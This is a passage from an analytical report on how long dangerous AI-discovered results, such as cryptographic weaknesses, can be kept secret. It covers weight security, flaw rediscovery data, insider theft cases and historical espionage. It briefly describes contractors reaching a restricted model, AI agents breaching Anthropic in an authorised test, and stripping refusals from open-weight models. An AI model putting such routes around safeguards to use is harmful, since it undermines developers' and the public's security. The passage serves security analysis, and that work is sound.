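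It also expects the job to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers are gaining from better models faster than defenders are. As it blocks other ways of accessing a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

Anthropic recommends a higher security standard to the industry than its own current one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's latest scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans for more capable models, names RAND's level 4 and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it would have to improve its security "quickly and dramatically".

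In reply to the Financial Times, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that stopping advanced state attackers would take more and would require governments and companies to work together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The newspaper did not report a different rating from either company. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and that governments should require them to.

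### What ratings for weights imply for results

These ratings describe how well the companies protect weights. Each of RAND's levels for insights includes the weights measures of the same level, so a company below level 3 for weights is also below level 3 for its insights as a whole. Its insights level may well be lower than its weights level, since protecting insights takes extra measures. On RAND's scale, then, neither company is likely to keep its general research from a state determined to get it.

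Some protections for model weights would also protect a result. rud.is lists ten that Anthropic uses, including two-person approval for access, hardware security keys and hourly logins for privileged accounts. Nearly all of them could protect a file describing an attack on a cipher as well as they protect a model. The exception is the limit on outgoing data, which relies on the weights being large, as Anthropic explains in a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering. None of the ten applies to what an employee remembers.

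Stolen weights could also expose a result that never leaked from the company itself. If a model found a weakness once, someone with a copy of the model can ask it the same question without the developer's safeguards. A result that came from a single prompt would be much easier to reproduce than one that took months of computing and expert guidance. The thief also has to know what to ask, which is one more reason for a developer not to announce what it has found.

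Containment can fail through access to a model, even if nobody gets its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several of Anthropic's models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and says they didn't get the weights.

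Containment is still possible, because parts of a company can be more secure than its overall rating suggests. OpenAI, for example, keeps sensitive work in separate stores. In perhaps a day, a company could also set up a locked room with a few computers that have never been online. The room wouldn't meet level 4, but it would block many of the 44 routes to anything that exists only there.

The harder problem is getting the result into a secure facility in the first place. An AI-generated result first appears wherever the model was running, and if nobody expected it, that is probably an ordinary research system with the company's usual security. By the time someone sees how dangerous the result is, copies may already be in logs, backups and other agents' working files. RAND warns that facilities for level 5 security can take years to build and approve. A developer that plans to look for dangerous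 results can prepare a facility first and run the model inside it, but one that stumbles on such a result during testing doesn't have that option.

### How long is long enough

RAND gives no probabilities, so any figure for a well-guarded result is a guess. Suppose the chance of escape is a constant 10 per cent a year. The chance that the result has escaped after *t* years is then 1 − 0.9ᵗ. This formula gives very different answers for the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found, depending on who needs protecting.

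| Who needs protection | Approximate time from December 2026 | Chance of escape by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic themselves | 6 months | 5% |
| US federal agencies, if they finish at the end of 2030 | 4 years | 34% |
| Large British organisations, if they finish at the end of 2035 | 9 years | 61% |

With the same protection, the secret is fairly likely to stay contained until the two companies have moved, but more likely than not to escape before the slowest organisations have. To limit the nine-year risk to 10 per cent, the developer would have to cut the yearly chance of escape to about 1.2 per cent.

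The chance of escape probably also changes over time. It should be highest in the first weeks, while stray copies remain on ordinary systems, and then fall as the developer removes them. It may rise again as people change jobs and more engineers learn about the weakness to repair it. Containment is therefore most plausible when the developer has prepared for the result and users can protect themselves within months, and much less plausible when the developer finds the result by accident and the defence takes a decade.

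## The view that others will find the same result anyway

Pessimists and defenders of containment disagree about whether a developer can keep a result secret, but this may matter less than either side thinks, because others also have AI models and could find the same result themselves. If a foreign agency would find an attack on a cipher in July anyway, stealing it in June gains the agency only a month.

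### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, made a version of this argument two days after the NSA's warning. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her the next day when they explained why they test their models' ability to break ciphers, and added that labs outside the United States are doing research too.

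The argument is especially strong for mathematics. A flaw in a cipher exists from the time the cipher is designed, and anyone with enough skill can find it. A developer that refuses to look for the flaw doesn't remove it, and loses the chance to warn people. If adversaries have similar models, or soon will, refusing mainly affects who finds the flaw first.

Goldwasser was writing about research rather than theft, and she doesn't conclude that secrecy is pointless. She objects to slowing discoveries but supports responsible disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves. *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that she also recommends combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that can switch between them. That would help no matter who found a weakness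 first. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she gains if people invest more in cryptography, but that doesn't determine whether her argument is sound.

The US government seems to have seen more value in delay. According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the administration asked the labs to pause this line of work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. That fear makes most sense if they expected China to take a long time to find the same thing on its own.

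So a lot depends on how long "soon" is.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

The best data on independent discovery concern software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study behind the 6.9-year average, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that a private research group, which they code-named BUSBY, had built up between 2002 and 2016. They thought the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public.

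About 40 per cent of the exploits became public over the whole 14 years. But an organisation with a stockpile would normally throw out exploits as they became public, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share that became public within shorter periods, excluding those that were already public. The median was 5.76 per cent for a year and 0.87 per cent for 90 days.

On those figures a secret flaw looks fairly safe, but they are hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years. RAND's estimate of that average assumes that outsiders discover flaws at a constant rate, which would have to be about 13.5 per cent a year, more than twice the published rate. Part of the gap arises because the average life covers only 127 exploits, while the yearly figure also counts flaws that vanished when the software's maker rewrote the code, and some whose status RAND couldn't determine. The yearly figure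 is also a median, so it doesn't reflect how high the rate rose in the worst years, and the rate varied a lot from year to year. A quarter of the exploits in the survival analysis became public within about 18 months.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery. It counted how many of the flaws recorded for several widely used products had more than one discoverer. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides that presents both studies, gives a breakdown from the first version of the work.

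| Software | Period | Flaws in sample | Duplicates | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 473 | 81 | 17.1% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
| All four | 2009–2016 | 2,649 | 268 | 10.1% |

The revised paper, from October 2017, raised Chrome's rate to 10.8 per cent and the overall rate to 12.7 per cent. OpenSSL, a library that handles encryption for much of the web, has by far the lowest rate. Its two duplicates are too few to prove anything, but a low rate wouldn't be surprising, because fewer people are able to look for flaws in cryptographic code.

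The timing of rediscoveries matters more than their total number. For Chrome and Android, over 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If that share holds for each product, a second person found at least 6 per cent of Chrome flaws and 13 per cent of Android flaws within a month. RAND's figure for rediscovery within three months is below 1 per cent.

### Why the two studies disagree

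The two studies measured different things. RAND followed flaws that one professional group had kept to itself and measured how often the public later found them too. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among flaws that had already come to light, in products that attract many bug hunters. These hunters tend to try the same new tools on the same new code in the same month, which would explain why so many duplicates come early. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different methods. Automatic testing, for example, finds different flaws from those an expert finds by reading the code.

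The 12.7 per cent isn't a yearly rate either. Once a maker fixes a flaw, people have little reason to report it again, so the count covers only a short period for many flaws. If those flaws had stayed open for years, many more people might have found them.

Neither study could measure how often people find a flaw and keep quiet. The security blogger hboeck objected that, without access to every other group's secret stockpile, RAND could not know how many of BUSBY's flaws outsiders had discovered. The think tank BASIC also thought the rate too low, because it leaves out other parties working on the same software. They are right if the rate is meant to measure all rediscovery. It is better to treat it as a minimum, because it covers only the flaws that outsiders both found and made public. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that someone else may already know about some of the exploits they counted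 as secret. They add that the flaws held by two rival states might overlap at a higher rate than the one they report, because both states look for similar flaws, or at a lower rate, because each needs only a few ways into any given target.

Both studies also predate AI models that can find flaws. According to Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, Chen Libo, a senior engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said that serious flaws used to appear once or twice a year and now appear in clusters. He called finding them "a fairly ordinary skill" for anyone with a frontier model. If he is right, the 2017 rates are too low for ordinary software today, perhaps by a lot.

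Their implications for a result from an unreleased model are less clear. If several developers are using similar models to attack the same famous ciphers, the situation resembles that of the many people hunting for Android bugs, and a second discovery could come within weeks. If one model is far ahead of the rest, its developer is more like BUSBY, with a method that outsiders don't have yet.

### Two secrets from the history of cryptography

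Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removed that step by giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, already had this method when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976, though the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) credits the two of them with the invention.

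James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman later published. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced their own version of Cocks's system, now known as RSA, in 1977. GCHQ did not make its work public until 1997.

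The secret held for 27 years, but keeping it made little difference. Outsiders matched Ellis's work after six years, Cocks's after four and Williamson's after two. They did so without a leak and without knowing there was anything to find.

In the other case, rediscovery took much longer. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the differences affect the output. Over many pairs, the patterns reveal information about the key. A team at IBM worked this out by 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher. The NSA knew about it too. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM team, explained in 1994 that they had strengthened DES against the attack and kept their reasons secret, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed a technique that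 worked against many other ciphers.

IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis for 16 years when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Users of DES had been protected all along, but FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, turned out to be badly exposed. Secrecy kept the technique from some attackers, but also from designers elsewhere who needed to protect new ciphers against it.

The gap between two years and 16 may reflect how many people wanted each answer. Outsiders could see that sharing keys was a nuisance and work on the problem, while few people outside government and a handful of companies studied how to attack modern ciphers in the 1970s. Two cases can't establish this, and they are a biased sample, because a secret that no outsider rediscovered might still be secret and so wouldn't appear in any history.

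Neither delay is a good forecast for 2026, because rediscovery may no longer have to wait for a few gifted people to become interested in the right problem. It may now need only a good enough model and someone to prompt it.

### How soon outsiders have an equal model

*Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, matter most here. A user can run one privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. Closed models give their developers more control. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. According to Global Times, Chinese users who ask leading foreign models security questions can already face identity checks or account suspensions.

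In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions gave a similar lag of three to six months for two leading Chinese models. The top American companies are even closer to one another.

Those figures probably understate how long a dangerous result stays exclusive. They compare models after release, but the cryptographic weaknesses came from models that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released. If a developer finds a result three months before releasing the model, and an open-weight model catches up three to six months after the release, outsiders lack an equal model for six to nine months.

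The estimates also average over many tests, and a model can match another on average while doing much worse on the hardest tasks. Chen said that Chinese models do well on clearly defined security tests but still lag in finding bugs in mature, widely deployed software. He was speaking at an event for Chinese models, so he had little reason to understate their abilities. Breaking a cipher that experts have studied for decades is more like finding those bugs than like passing a clearly defined test.

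Government agencies and other large organisations need years to replace their encryption. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind, a developer can't expect to remain the only one able to find a given weakness for that long.

### An equal model still has to get the same question

Even with a model that could find a result, somebody has to ask about the right target, pay for enough computing, and recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones.

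Some questions are so obvious that everybody will ask them. An intelligence agency with a strong new model will surely try it on the ciphers that protect banks and governments. According to Axios's report, as reposted by interstice, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption, although Google's progress was smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement doesn't say whether they found the same weaknesses, so their findings show that similar models can succeed at similar work, but not that they reach identical results.

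Others are less likely to find the same result soon if it came from an unusual question. If a researcher combines two obscure areas of biology and a model returns a dangerous method, it might be years before anyone else thinks to combine them. The same is true of a result that a model reached as a side effect of another task, because even the model's developer didn't ask for it.

Computing power matters because models don't give the same answer every time. Suppose each run of a model independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain attack. The chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent after 100 runs, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 99 per cent after 5,000. A weaker model that succeeds once in 10,000 runs needs about ten times as many runs for the same chance, so an outsider with enough computing power can make up for an inferior model,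 unless that model never takes the crucial step.

Developers know how hard a result was for their own models to find, which is some of the best evidence on how soon others will find it. If one prompt was enough, users of the next good open-weight model may find it within weeks of that model's release. Zvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of more than 20 cryptographers, has asked the labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent. This information would help defenders judge how much time they have. It would also help attackers decide where to use their computing power, so a developer might want to share some of it only in private.

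### Who finds it

The studies of software flaws mostly measured rediscovery by people who made their findings public. Disclosure usually helps, because the software's maker can then issue a fix. RAND's 5.76 per cent is therefore closer to the yearly chance that a secretly held flaw stops being usable than to the chance that an adversary finds the same flaw. Attackers have strong reasons to hide what they find, so their rate of rediscovery could be higher or lower.

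In the first version of *Taking Stock*, published in July 2017, Herr and colleagues tried to estimate the harm by combining their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was using. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year. That figure is an upper limit, and it depends on a guess about a secret stockpile. Still, it would mean that governments regularly leave their own citizens open to attack when they keep flaws secret, because others find the same flaws.

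Someone who finds a way to break a cipher can cause harm even with good intentions. Replacing a cipher takes years, so an academic who publishes the attack gives it to attackers long before most users can switch. A second AI developer that finds the weakness and keeps it secret does less damage, but the secret can then leak from either company, through its staff or a breach of its network. Independent discovery can therefore make escape more likely as well as less important.

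A leak may also reach people who would never have found the result themselves. A state with thousands of mathematicians and large data centres might gain a few months by stealing an attack, but a criminal gang that couldn't have run the search gains the entire attack, if the method is simple enough to use. The view that others will find the result anyway is therefore most convincing for the few rivals nearly as capable as the developer, and much less so for everyone else.

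### What a few months are worth

A six-month lead could cover the whole defence window for OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems, but only about an eighth of the window for US federal agencies and an eighteenth for large British organisations. The early months may be worth more than their share of the window, because defenders can protect their most important systems first, as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do.

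How quickly a thief can use the result matters too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* compares cryptography with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies had details of the American design before its first test, yet the Soviet Union took another four years to build its own. A mathematical breakthrough can be used almost as soon as it is known. That is roughly true of an attack that runs on ordinary computers, though not of one that needs a quantum computer nobody has built. If a thief can use the result at once, a theft that comes months before independent discovery allows months of real attacks.

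The developer can also affect when others find a result, because news of it can speed up their discovery, as seems to have happened with Google's quantum circuits. Professional exploit writers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint that a bug exists in a particular piece of code is enough for an experienced exploit writer to find it, and that once one flaw becomes public, many people search the same code for more.

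The figures for repeated runs show why a hint helps so much. An outsider who doesn't know whether an attack exists may reasonably give up after 100 failed runs, even though that many runs would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If they know that another model succeeded, they have good reason to pay for 5,000. A developer that announces a result may therefore be partly responsible for others finding it, even if it says they would have found it anyway.

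## How often staff, spies and intruders take results out

A stolen result is most useful in the months before anyone else finds it, so it matters how often people steal them. Since 2022, insiders or outsiders have reached or removed internal material at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and, if the claims in its lawsuits are true, xAI. In the known cases, no one took a dangerous finding that a developer had restricted to a few people. This suggests that such findings tend to stay contained, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because developers have had few of them to lose and competent thieves leave little trace.

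### Employees who copied files

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, has gone furthest in court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. He still had his job about a year and a half after he started copying, so Google either hadn't noticed or hadn't acted.

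By that time Ding had founded an AI company in China and was telling investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He is appealing, according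 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Some news stories still say he stole for China or gave it the material. The surviving verdict establishes only that he stole trade secrets, not that anyone else built something with them.

The case against Xuechen Li rests much more on allegation. Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which accuses him of uploading its entire code base to a personal account before leaving for OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI says he sold about $7 million of its shares, quit three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide the theft. This is xAI's account of the admission, and no trial has tested it.

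xAI sued Li in late August 2025, a month after OpenAI offered him a job. A temporary restraining order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) then barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. Such an order requires a judge to find the evidence strong enough for emergency action, which is well short of a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported a criminal investigation as well. OpenAI withdrew its offer and Li never started work there.

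xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, gave xAI a chance to improve its complaint, and dismissed it again on 15 June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Neither ruling cleared Li, because OpenAI was the only defendant.

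The same lawsuit covers a group of eight engineers and executives who left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes what xAI said about each. Besides Li, xAI accused one of copying files, including a recording of a meeting with Musk. Two admitted keeping work chats on their own devices after they left and later sharing the information with an unidentified third party. Another tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. xAI didn't claim that two others had taken anything.

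About half of the eight allegedly kept something. That share is probably too high for departing staff in general, because xAI sued over people it suspected. But the two who kept their chats may be the most typical, since they didn't need to plan a theft. A chat is also long enough to hold a mathematical idea.

### Intruders and a recording device

The intruder who took details of GPT-4 got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public didn't learn of the intrusion until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. How long the intruder had access isn't public. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, which would put them near the bottom of RAND's scale. After the intrusion, Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, sent some board members a memo he had written in 2023 called "OpenAI is China's leading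 AI lab", according to NDTV.

The only known case of alleged eavesdropping inside a frontier developer happened at OpenAI in autumn 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that the company thinks someone installed the device in an executive conference room around 28 September, and that the company found it two days later. Prosecutors say meetings in the room often covered confidential matters, including research. On 5 October security staff found a second device in an unattended bag that also held an engineer's wallet and identification.

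Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting conversations or trying to. They don't explain in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. But his lawyer pointed out, in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, that he is not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and called the allegations "wholly out of character". He has pleaded not guilty.

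OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That list doesn't include conversations, which a hidden microphone would pick up. The charge covers an attempt as well as a success, so a conviction wouldn't show whether any research got out.

The two best-known intrusions of 2026 were authorised tests, in which companies pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. The Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's internal code on 25 July. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. The researchers say they stopped at once and neither studied nor downloaded the code, so it is unknown how long an intruder who didn't report the flaw could have stayed.

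In the second test, in October, AI agents from the start-up Cathedral got into internal Anthropic systems in less than 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which summarised the Washington Post's story. The researchers didn't reach source code or weights. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

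The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of the test by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells cyber defence to the US government, so it benefits when people are alarmed about security. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. The source code was out of reach, but that matters little for a result small enough to fit in a Slack message.

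The most complete escape of the year was accidental. In late March Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. Five days later it mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and within hours outside developers had copied about 512,000 lines, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026).

| Case | How firmly established | Time unnoticed | Did technical material get out? |
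|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from May 2022 | Guilty verdict for theft, under appeal | Up to a year and a half | Yes, over 2,000 pages |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | OpenAI acknowledges it | Not public | Yes, details of GPT-4 |
| xAI, summer 2025 | Allegation, and an admission reported by xAI | Probably weeks | Allegedly the whole code base, though not shown to have reached a rival |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Company error | Not public | Yes, 512,000 lines of code |
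| OpenAI, July 2026 | Authorised test | The testers reported it themselves | No, according to the testers |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Criminal charge, which the accused denies | About two days | Unknown |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Test that Anthropic says broke its rules | Anthropic noticed part of it | The testers saw internal messages |

Most of this material was widely used inside the company or open to many of its staff. The cases therefore support the former employees' claim that ordinary research secrets get out, but they are much weaker evidence about a finding that ten people keep in a separate store.

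### What people take with them in their heads

Most knowledge that leaves a company leaves legally, when someone changes jobs. An engineer can't lawfully give a new employer a specific trade secret but can use general skill and experience there, and the two are hard to tell apart. California law makes it even harder for a company to intervene. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the trade-secret law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that courts there reject "inevitable disclosure", the argument that a former employee is bound to use the company's secrets in a similar job. The company has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly.

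In his classic study *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed a random sample of 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally had detailed information on how the product or process worked within about a year of its development. Processes leaked more slowly than products, probably because a firm can keep a process inside its own factory.

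News of a decision is close to what this report calls existence disclosure, and detailed information about how something works is close to what it calls escape. The firms Mansfield studied lost both within a year or so, and this didn't require spies. He listed ordinary channels, including staff who moved to other firms, engineers who talked to friends elsewhere, conferences, suppliers, customers, patent applications and rivals who took products apart.

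AI techniques may spread in less than a year, because the leading developers are close together and many of their researchers know one another. A guarded weakness in a cipher would probably stay secret for far longer than a year, because it has no customers or suppliers, appears in no patent and can't be reverse-engineered from a product. Mansfield's estimate also relies on what firms told him, and a firm may not know exactly when a rival learned something.

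Staff often move between AI developers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in its 2025 report on tech hiring that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its recruits for two years, Google DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent. If ten people hold a result and each independently has the same chance of staying, the chance that at least one leaves within two years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, at Anthropic's rate and 98 per cent at OpenAI's. A company can improve those odds by choosing long-serving staff or paying them to stay, but it can't expect to keep all ten for the four years that US federal agencies have to replace their encryption.

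When a researcher leaves for a rival, however, a result they know escapes only if they tell someone or use it at the new job. They have more reason to do so with a training technique than with a dangerous finding. A better way of training models would help the rival, and may be why it offered them the job. An AI company has little commercial use for a way to break encryption, and the researcher could face prosecution for passing it on.

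The danger is greater after someone leaves, because the company can no longer monitor their devices, restrict their travel or notice that they have money troubles. A spy can then approach them unobserved.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-documented espionage against guarded research happened at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. Historians know of four Soviet spies there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed on the most. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived in his teens, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on other information about the same bomb design. Oscar Seborer, an engineer, worked on the bomb's electrical systems, but it is less clear exactly what he gave the Soviet Union. At least two more spies, George Koval and Alan Nunn May, worked elsewhere in the Allied programme.

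The important secret was implosion, a way of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing its core. Los Alamos made implosion its main effort in August 1944. Fuchs handed over a written account of it in February 1945 and a much fuller description of the bomb in June. The central idea therefore got out of a remote, guarded site with censored mail in about six months.

If about 2,000 people worked in the laboratory, four spies would be 0.2 per cent of them, less than half the lowest non-zero share of compromised staff in Dean's forecast. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one spy, and a group of ten would have a 2 per cent chance. The comparison is inexact because Dean was thinking of the most important people in the whole project, and the four are only the spies who have come to light.

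General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss one another's work, because the problems were too closely connected to solve separately. Supporters of strict compartments can fairly say that nobody tried them on the bomb's design, but Oppenheimer's reason for open discussion applies to AI research too.

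Screening didn't work well either. Fuchs was already a Soviet source when Britain sent him, and the Americans had relied on British checks. Hall volunteered to spy after he arrived. Both acted out of political conviction rather than for money, and a background check for debts or foreign employers wouldn't have revealed that. An AI developer has a similar problem with an employee who comes to believe the company shouldn't keep a discovery to itself.

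Estimates of how much time the spies saved are fairly modest. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated 18 months or more, and the Department of Energy's own history of the project estimates at least 12 to 18 months. Soviet scientists already knew a lot of the physics and still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A stolen attack on a cipher may need no such work, so it could save a thief more time.

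### Why successful thefts are missing from the record

The laboratory's guards caught none of the four Los Alamos spies in the act. American codebreakers identified Fuchs by reading Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950, five years after he described implosion to the Soviets. His confession led the FBI to a courier he had shared with Greenglass, and through the courier to Greenglass. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, partly because doing so would have revealed the codebreaking, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes, two historians of Soviet espionage, publicly identified Seborer in 2019.

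If thefts from AI developers take as long to surface, most recent ones are still hidden. Suppose every theft eventually comes to light, at a constant rate and after five years on average. The chance that a theft has come to light after *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/5), or 18 per cent after one year and 45 per cent after three. For each known theft from a year ago, there would be five or six in total. If the average delay were only one year, there would be between one and two.

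Randy Watt, who runs a security firm, gave a similar number after the arrest at OpenAI, saying that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That is a rule of thumb from someone who sells threat assessments to companies. It is close to the calculated number by coincidence, since the five years used in the calculation is a guess based on a few old cases.

Modern companies have advantages that Los Alamos lacked. They can log every time someone opens a file, and OpenAI found the recording device within about two days. But companies can use logs to catch people who copy files, not someone who reads half a page and remembers it, so the cases that reach court are mostly about bulk copying. Ding took thousands of pages and promoted his plans to investors, while a careful spy after one result would do neither.

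Victims often can't tell whether anyone used what they lost. Beck Reed Riden point to a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a rival of using its code. WeRide's former chief executive had founded the rival, which demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently so fast. That argument rarely works for AI models, because new abilities appear all the time and a company can seldom trace one to a particular technique. The use of a stolen method for breaking a cipher can also go unnoticed. An intelligence agency that quietly read other countries' messages would give them no reason to suspect a theft, although a criminal gang that emptied bank accounts soon would.

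Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. The 2023 intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Authorised tests are overrepresented in the record because security firms like to publicise them. These tests measure whether someone can get in rather than how often anyone does.

Some of the bias is toward overstating the risk. A company suing a rival, as xAI did, has reason to make its losses sound large, and security vendors have reason to make break-ins sound easy. OpenAI's staff training includes a story about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground, which is a useful warning but shouldn't be counted as an actual case.

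Known cases set a minimum for how often ordinary technical secrets get out of leading AI developers. Outsiders or employees took such material from at least two American developers, Google and OpenAI, between 2022 and the end of 2023, and Anthropic released some by accident in 2026. These cases make it hard to argue that research shared widely within a developer is very unlikely to get out within a few years. They don't set a useful maximum, because the record would look much the same whether foreign agencies had one source inside these companies or twenty.

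Four years of past cases may also understate next year's risk if each new generation of models helps attackers more than defenders. The Hacktron researchers tried one Anthropic model without success, then got what they needed from a newer one.

There is almost no record of how often dangerous results known to only ten people are taken. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced this month are among the first results of this kind that the public has heard about. No theft of them has come to light, but if one happened this month and took as long to discover as Fuchs's did, it wouldn't become known until about 2031. US federal agencies are supposed to have replaced the affected encryption by then, so they may have to finish replacing it without knowing whether the weaknesses were stolen.

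## Whether the developer reveals the result itself

A result can get out even if nobody steals it, because the developer may choose to reveal it. Researchers want credit for a discovery before someone else publishes it. Customers want evidence that the latest model can do original work, and so do the investors OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to. If a model has broken something people rely on, those people need a warning, and the developer can hardly warn them without revealing that it has found something.

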